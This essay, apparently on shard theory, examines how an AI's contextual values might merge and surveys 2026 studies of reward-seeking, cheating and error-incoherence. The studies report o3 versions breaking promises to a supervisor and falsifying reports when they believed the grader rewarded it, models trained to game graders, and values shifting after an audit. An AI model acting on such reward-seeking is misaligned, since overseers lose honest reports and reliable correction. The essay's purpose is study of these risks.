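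The coherence argument doesn't determine how much weight an agent will give each of its values. Suppose the dogs-and-diamonds agent stops daydreaming and adopts a new utility function that weights dogs and diamonds. Any weight on diamonds between 0.45 and 0.70 leaves it with at least the 3 diamonds and 6 dogs it had before. At 0.45 it ends up with 3 diamonds and 11 dogs, and at 0.70 with about 4.7 diamonds and 6 dogs. The agent is perfectly consistent at either weight, so knowing that an agent will become consistent tells us little about what it will want.

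The terms also depend on which values take part, and Turner specifies that the handshake is among the shards active at the time. In his story, the human approval shard is weak and activates mainly near people, in settings like those early in training, so it could have almost no influence on the outcome. That is acceptable in the story, where the AI kills everyone and the only aim is for it to make diamonds, but it would matter a great deal if the aim were an AI that cared about people.

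### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that reflection could undo the values that training had produced. An AI has to learn to think to pass Turner's harder tasks, and Soares expected this to reward many goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the diamond-related goals might be about glittering things or stones cut in a certain style. Once the AI began to reflect on these goals, the result would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts between them.

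Soares gave two human examples. In the first, most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, yet someone can drop a nuclear bomb. A person who noticed this inconsistency could resolve it by deciding to care about distant people as much as nearby ones, or to care about nearby people as little as distant ones. In the second, someone greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. We can't infer from the strength of the enjoyment that it would outlast the unease after reflection.

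Turner answered that an AI that decides mainly by whether a plan leads to more diamonds won't adopt a utility function that leads to fewer. He accepted that a strong influence could disappear, but thought this would happen for understandable reasons. A taste for mockery conflicts directly with kindness and empathy, so those values weigh against keeping it. But values for diamonds and staples compete only for materials, which the AI can divide between them, for instance by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples.

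This reply works only if the diamond value is strong when the AI reflects, as Turner's wording allows. Shard theory gives a reason to doubt that it would be, because reflection is also a context, and a shard that reward strengthened in mazes may be only weakly active while the AI thinks about its own values. One participant in the discussion suggested that the values closest to the AI's planning, such as seeking power or doing science, would have the most influence during reflection. Another was more hopeful, suggesting that developers could have the AI reflect during training and reward it for reaching the right conclusions.

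Soares's examples therefore show that we can't use how strongly a value affects ordinary behaviour to predict whether it will survive reflection, but they don't show that the diamond value would vanish. Turner's case needs evidence about which values are active during reflection, and his proposal lists how to make the diamond shard survive this stage as an open problem.

### When every part can gain

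Bargaining also assumes that some deal would benefit all the values. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proves when such deals can exist in a simple model of subagents. Ngo had complained that shard theory neglects how rational agents emerge from their parts, and the paper attempts to describe that process mathematically.

In the model, each subagent $i$ is a probability distribution $P_i$ over a finite set of outcomes, all with probability above zero. The utility it assigns to an outcome is $\log P_i(o)$, so it most prefers whatever it makes most likely. Lee and colleagues chose this utility because language models learn to predict text by maximising log-probability. The combined agent has the distribution

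$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ are positive and add up to 1. This is the same rule as in the weighted model of the mouse, with the context held fixed. A subagent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined distribution than under its own:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i] > \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

The main theorem is that two different subagents can't both gain if there are only two outcomes, whatever the weights, but with three or more outcomes there are groups of any size in which every member gains. The first part holds because the combined probability of each outcome lies between the two subagents' own probabilities. If one gives the cheese 80% and the other 90%, the combination might give it 85%, which is a gain for the first and a loss for the second.

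A third outcome makes compromise possible. Suppose both subagents mostly favour a spot midway between the cheese and the corner:

| | Cheese | Corner | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese subagent | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| Corner subagent | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Combined, with equal weights | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because the combination avoids the outcomes that either one strongly dislikes. Averaging the two distributions would instead leave the middle at 80% and lower each subagent's expected utility to −0.81. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging never raises every subagent's expected utility. It is equivalent to choosing at random which subagent decides, and each does badly when another is chosen.

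Some of their other theorems make bargaining look less secure. For some groups, no choice of weights benefits everyone. Even when a subagent gains, some of the smaller subagents within it can lose. By analogy, a deal that benefited the diamond shard overall could make its subshard for looking at diamonds worse off.

The theorem doesn't show that trained networks contain shards. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution of this kind factors into as many distinct subagents as one likes, so the existence of a decomposition isn't evidence of how a network works. They add that the components need not correspond to identifiable circuits. The model also describes a single decision, so it doesn't explain why separate parts would join or whether they would stay together in another context. Finally, it equates a subagent's predictions with its preferences, which may not hold for a shard, since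 a baby's juice shard can bid for juice even when juice is unlikely.

### Takeover by a strategic shard

Values can also become unified because one of them comes to dominate the others. Chan pointed out that when a health shard keeps someone away from the sweet shop, the craving for sweets no longer earns reward. The health shard still earns reward, so its influence grows over time.

Chan illustrated this with a toy model in which each shard has a score $\ell_i$ and the agent follows its advice with probability

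$$P(\text{follow } i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

If health and the craving both start with a score of 1, the agent follows each half the time. If the score for health rises to 4 and the craving stays at 1, the agent follows the craving 4.7% of the time. If health rises to 7, this falls to 0.25%, so the craving has lost nearly all its influence even though its own score hasn't changed. Chan added that pressure during training to remove unneeded circuits would probably speed this up.

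The toy model gives each shard one score for all contexts, so it leaves out context dependence, the main feature of shards. An agent that stays away from the sweet shop earns no reward for resisting sweets there, so its health shard might not become much stronger there. If health had a score of 7 elsewhere but only 2 inside the shop, the agent would still follow the craving there 27% of the time. The health shard could therefore seem to have taken over completely in every situation the agent normally enters, even if it hasn't in one the agent has learned to avoid.

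Turner's work suggests that values that pursue something may become stronger relative to values that forbid something, even if the prohibitions were strong at first. A juice shard leads a baby to more juice, which gives reward more chances to strengthen the shard. A rule such as "if about to kill someone, don't" has no similar effect, because following it doesn't lead to more situations in which the rule activates and earns reward. This is worrying for alignment because many of the values people most want an AI to have are prohibitions.

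It is less clear that one shard could outmanoeuvre others that would oppose it. Turner imagined an atheist, Alice, who is dating a religious man. The shards that favour pleasing him lead her to attend church for reasons that sound harmless, such as showing respect, and attending gradually builds a religious shard. A reader objected that all her shards use the same world model, so the atheist shard should bid against the plan because the model predicts her conversion. Turner replied that some planning may be subconscious, so some shards may not have access to every prediction. If so, a shared world model doesn't guarantee that every shard can oppose the plans that threaten it.

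Chan was unsure whether increasing coherence would look like a power grab or more like shards merging and reconciling. In Turner's diamond story it is partly both, because the shards that training had already made strongest dominate the handshake.

### Gradual merging

Ngo's essay *Value systematization* describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Values can merge this way without a bargain between them or one of them becoming dominant. Ngo's example is an extreme case, in which someone begins by valuing honesty and ends up a utilitarian. In a milder case, someone's separate concerns about harm to nature become a general commitment to the environment.

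Ngo describes this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism (keeping existing values and goals). Neural network training has a known bias towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen it. Training also changes a network in small steps, which favours conservatism. The agent may also affect the outcome by reasoning about how to trade off its goals in a new situation, and training may then build its conclusion into the weights.

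The merged value can differ considerably from the ones it replaces. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value gaining power over the world, which covers all three. One that values human morality and cooperation with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents.

One critic asked why an agent would ever merge its values. If it cares about three things and finds a simple idea behind them, it can use that idea as a shortcut and occasionally check that it still serves the original three. Ngo replied that the original values often aren't well defined. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may have no way to decide when they conflict, and may not be sure what counts as a lie. A broader value settles such questions, but it also changes what the older values meant. The critic thought this unnecessary because an agent with two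 clear values can add them up.

The critic's point is strong against agents that already have precise utilities for each value, but a shard is unlikely to be that precise. A juice shard developed from cases involving juice, and nothing in its history determines how much juice is worth compared with something the baby has never encountered. Ngo's reply therefore fits shards better than it fits the agents the critic had in mind, but it doesn't show how far the values would merge. Ngo expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains have less capacity and less data and so need simple rules more. He also describes the opposite process, in which broad values become narrower. For example, an AI that valued acquiring resources might come to value only money if money were the only resource in its later training.

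### What each route would leave in the network

All three routes could produce an agent that trades dogs against diamonds at the same rate everywhere. Inside the network, the typical results would differ:

| Route | What researchers would find | Effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | A compact score that compares all outcomes | Changing one weight in the score shifts the trade-off in every context |
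| Takeover | One dominant circuit, with remnants of its rivals | Removing the dominant circuit changes most choices, and old values may return |
| Gradual merging | Many circuits that behave as if unified | Changing one circuit affects mainly the contexts it handles |

Shard theory says that an agent with contextual values should lack a site like the compact score. Finding one in a highly capable agent would not refute the theory's account of how values form, because Turner expects many such agents to construct something like it. It would be much stronger evidence against the theory if the agent could not reflect on or change itself.

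An agent with many circuits that behave as if they were unified is the hardest case to recognise. The edit-transfer test would give a ratio near 0, as it would for separate values, so researchers would also have to compare the unedited agent's trade-offs across contexts.

The route by which values merge does not fully determine the result. Shards could bargain by adjusting their bids without building a shared score, which would also leave many coordinated circuits. Gradual merging could end in a single compact value if the pressure toward simplicity were strong enough. To tell the routes apart, researchers would have to compare copies of the network saved during training. In a takeover, one shard's influence should grow as the others stop activating. In a bargain, several shards should remain strong while their relative weights become the same across contexts. Gradual merging should produce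 a new, broader representation that increasingly predicts what the older circuits do.

Such checks could also come too early. Ngo suggests that an AI might not merge its values until it meets a new kind of situation, like a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. An auditor who examined the network before then would find the old values and no sign of deception, because the merged values wouldn't exist yet.

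Unfamiliar situations can also test Turner's view against Dai's. If an agent has made itself consistent only where it expects to act, its trade-offs should agree across familiar contexts and diverge in unfamiliar ones. If it has adopted a full utility function, its trade-offs should agree in both.

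## Evidence on whether values merge in more capable models

Researchers use "coherence" for three properties that an agent can have separately: choosing the same way each time it faces the same situation, applying the same priorities in different contexts, and having a single internal mechanism that sets its priorities in every context. A mouse that always goes to the cheese in grey mazes and always to the corner in otherwise identical blue ones is consistent over repeated runs but not across contexts. A mouse that goes to the cheese 73% of the time in both colours has the same priorities in both, although two runs through the same maze may end in different places. A mouse that always goes to the cheese could be using one circuit for both colours or a separate circuit for each.

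Shard theory's distinctive claim is about consistency across contexts. In the best-known scaling result, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fit a utility function better, but this is mostly about how well a model's answers agree with one another within a single context. To show that values merge as models become more capable, researchers would also have to compare answers across contexts, at several model sizes or stages of training.

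### The selection argument

The coherence argument for merging relies on the agent noticing that its conflicting values waste resources. In Lawrence Chan's 2022 argument, the training process merges the values, so the agent doesn't have to notice the waste.

In a narrow task, many things accompany every reward, as the cheese and the corner did for the first mouse. If developers move the cheese around, the corner no longer accompanies every reward, and if they add tasks without cheese, such as fixing code, neither does the cheese. Suppose 100 things accompany every reward at first, and each has a 90% chance of still doing so each time developers add a new kind of task. About 35 would remain after ten additions, and most likely none after fifty. Reward itself can't drop out, so Chan expected varied training to favour strategies that aim at it directly.

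The result would be a single value, reward, shared across every context where something grades the agent. Developers use reward as a stand-in for what they want, so this wouldn't be the value they intended. A model that aims at reward will also do whatever the grader scores highly by mistake.

Chan drew part of this intuition from research on misleading correlations in training data, where rebalancing the data and retraining generally removes many of them. The CoinRun agent fits this pattern, since placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made the agent run past it much less often.

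However, the argument rules out only by-products that have to work in every task. A network could aim at cheese in mazes and at passing tests in coding, with each aim perfectly correlated with reward in its own kind of task. It would then earn as much reward as a network that aimed at reward itself. So the argument also needs a reason why one general strategy would beat a collection of local ones.

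Steve Byrnes raised a different objection. He argued that developers don't want their models to cheat, so they will choose training methods and architectures that avoid it, at least if this is straightforward and they can get feedback. These choices form an outer loop around the training run and can keep it from reaching the policy that earns the most reward.

Chan replied that developers need some measure to judge whether a run has gone well. If they stop training when a second measure looks good, they select for a combination of the two, and the model may learn to aim at both. Chan also doubted that developers would use a second measure, since training directly on the measure they care about usually gives the best performance on it.

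Byrnes's reply depends on the quality of the feedback. Developers who can see that a run is producing a reward-seeker can change the run. But they won't see this in ordinary training scores, because a model that has the goal of getting the grader's approval and one that has the goal of doing what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

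Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a reason why a general strategy might prevail. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

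A simplified calculation, which is an illustration and not the framework's own equation, shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose that in each environment a model uses a local trick in 10% of attempts, and in 1% it uses a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. Both earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average reward is 0.11. By the rule for competing options, $\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$, an average update pushes the trick up by 0.089 and the general strategy by 0.0089. Developers divide 1,000 updates equally among the environments. If the probabilities stayed at their starting values, the total pushes would be:

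| Number of environments | Push on each local trick | Push on the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 8.9 |

Each trick gains only from its own environment, while the general strategy gains from all of them. The general strategy catches up with the tricks at ten environments because the model initially uses it a tenth as often. If it started at 0.1% instead of 1%, it would need 100 environments. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when its initial likelihood and the variety in training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

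The calculation assumes that the general strategy's gains in one environment carry over fully to the others. If only a tenth carried over, its push in each of 100 environments would be about 0.97, slightly more than the local trick's 0.89. A model could then learn to think about graders in coding tasks but rarely in conversation, which would make its reward-seeking contextual too.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends a vocabulary that makes this easy to express. Betley quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". Particular contexts can activate a pattern, and selection increases or reduces its influence. This is nearly the definition of a shard, and one of the examples is Turner's trash-grabbing robot. In these terms, the selection argument predicts one pattern with a very wide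 range of triggers. Shard theory can describe such an agent, but most of its account of many competing values would be unnecessary.

Training on varied environments doesn't necessarily produce a general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that alternates between objectives, as the training of current language models does. It distinguishes three outcomes, which are generalists that use one approach everywhere, conditional policies that behave differently in each environment, and "strategy churn", in which training keeps replacing one strategy with another. The essay argues that the outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there is to share circuitry.

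Greater capability could push a model's values toward merging or toward staying separate. A more capable model is better at working out what a grader will reward, which helps a general strategy that applies across environments. But it is also better at telling environments apart, which makes it easier to keep a separate policy for each.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether reward-seeking grows during training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The tests used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in one capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

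To measure this, they changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither style is better, so a model that uses the grader's preferred style does so because of the grader.

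Højmark and colleagues always gave the two parties opposite preferences because models that learned only one party's preference in early trials assumed that others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The researchers taught the preferences through documents instead of stating them in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such a prompt or recognise it as a test.

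They measure how much a model sides with the grader as a difference in log-odds, the scale used for the edit-transfer test. They take the log-odds that the model uses a style when it believes the grader wants that style and the other party wants the alternative, then subtract the log-odds that it uses the same style when it believes their preferences are swapped.

The researchers compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law on three matters of coding style. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party it was paired with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later versions had simply learned the documents better, those gaps should have widened too, so the result helps rule out that explanation.

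They then studied honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish the job only by breaking that promise. One copy's documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
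|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. So more training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, rather than simply making it less honest. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

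Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on graded tasks. On one choice of coding style, a cheating version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Cheating on a test and choosing a coding style have little in common apart from the grader, so the models had probably learned something more general than a set of ways to cheat.

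These results are evidence about consistency across only a narrow range of contexts. The increase was clear on short programming problems and in the promise task. It was smaller on practical programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma, where the gap may not have grown at all for some pairs of parties. Nearly all the tasks involved code, where developers apply reinforcement learning most heavily. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input. They suggest that in ordinary chat a model might rely on habits that please users, while in tasks that resemble its training it might reason about graders.

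The effect may also be specific to certain training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic grading. Olmo 3 differs from the model that showed the effect in too many ways to identify the cause. Its reinforcement learning might have been too short or not varied enough, or the documents might have changed its beliefs less.

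The experiment on o3 also measures only behaviour, so it can't show whether a shared mechanism produces the shift. For evidence from inside a model, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model represents environments where cheating is easy differently from those where it is hard, and the difference grew over training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation affects what the model does in training. A further experiment would be needed to show whether it also affects ordinary conversations or outweighs the model's other values there.

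### Errors that vary between attempts

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't serve any stable goal. The experiments measure consistency across repeated attempts at the same task, so this conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that capable models become more unified.

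They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much single answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. The main results use a version of this split based on probabilities, but squared error gives similar results and is easier to work out by hand. For a question with four options, three patterns of answers would score as follows:

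| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| The right option 90% of the time, one wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence because its few mistakes are unsystematic. Error-incoherence can therefore rise without a model making more errors.

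Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, software tasks and questions about AI risk. Difficulty could explain part of the pattern, since models reason longer about harder questions. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning than the median still had more inconsistent errors, with about the same accuracy.

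The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty on a general knowledge test. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more systematic as the models grew. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias on these questions fell faster than variance as the models grew.

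Hägele and colleagues found a similar result in a simpler experiment, where they trained networks of several sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias again fell much faster than variance. They infer that larger networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it steadily over many steps. Since the training contained only one objective, the experiment can't show whether several would merge.

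Variance between attempts is different from values that change with context. If the cheese counts as the right answer, the mouse that always goes to the cheese in grey mazes and always to the corner in blue ones has an error-incoherence of 0%, because it does the same thing every time in any given maze. Yet its values depend entirely on the maze's colour. The mouse that goes to the cheese 73% of the time in every maze applies the same standard in both colours, but has an error-incoherence of 73%.

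The result depends on what researchers hold fixed. If they ignored the colour of the walls and pooled equal numbers of runs from both kinds of maze, the first mouse would go to the cheese half the time and have an error-incoherence of 50%. In their science and general knowledge tests, Hägele and colleagues varied the sample questions that came before the real one, so some sensitivity to context may count as variance in their results. They didn't change the model's role or task between attempts.

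Averaging can separate bias from variance. When researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If the first mouse ran blue mazes 100 times, its average destination would still be the corner. A difference between contexts that remains after averaging isn't due to chance variation, but it could come from a difference in beliefs.

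Their conclusion about stable goals also applies only to tasks on which they think the developers specified the training objective well. Where it is badly specified, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. The late version of o3 may be an example, since its rate of broken promises ranged from 9% to 87% depending on what it believed its grader wanted. A model can be erratic on hard problems and still systematically do what it believes its grader wants.

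### How far trained values spread

Other experiments from 2026 measured how far a value spreads beyond the context it was trained in. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI researchers supplemented a model's usual reinforcement learning with a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being in realistic conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved its results on tests of deception and reward hacking, and training without any health or science conversations improved its results on health.

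This counts against a version of shard theory in which a model learns honesty separately in each area of life. It doesn't show that the model's values merged with one another, because the benchmarks score each trait on its own. A model could become more truthful and kinder everywhere, and still favour truth over kindness in a medical conversation but do the reverse in a classroom.

Cheating spread less widely in the Claude model that Anthropic trained on environments where it could cheat. The model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader. Astral Codex Ten calls this surprising because the skills that models learn from automatically graded tasks carry over to normal use. The article suggests that the model may have seen cheating as serving a good cause, so it had no reason to think of itself as a villain. Another possible explanation is that a visible grader makes graded tasks easy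 to distinguish from conversations, while conversations about health and education resemble each other. Training could then produce cheating that depends on a visible grader and honesty that applies more generally.

The article also describes a theory from *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the essay that called many of language models' faults reflexes. The theory is that reflexes such as a clickbait writing style carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, but goal-seeking such as hacking a benchmark doesn't. If this is right, it would count against the idea that the most strategic shards will take over, because the least strategic influences would have the widest reach. However, the essay bases the theory largely on everyday use of two models, and o3's broken promises show that a model's sensitivity to its grader can extend beyond a single type of task.

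The best-supported kind of consolidation is one influence spreading across related contexts. Reward-seeking spread across coding tasks during o3's training, and honesty and similar traits spread across subjects in OpenAI's later experiment. There is much less evidence that several values merge into one standard. None of these experiments measured how a model trades one value against another in different contexts as it becomes more capable. Evidence for a shared mechanism is also limited, since the grader representation in Claude Fable 5 is only known to affect behaviour in training environments.
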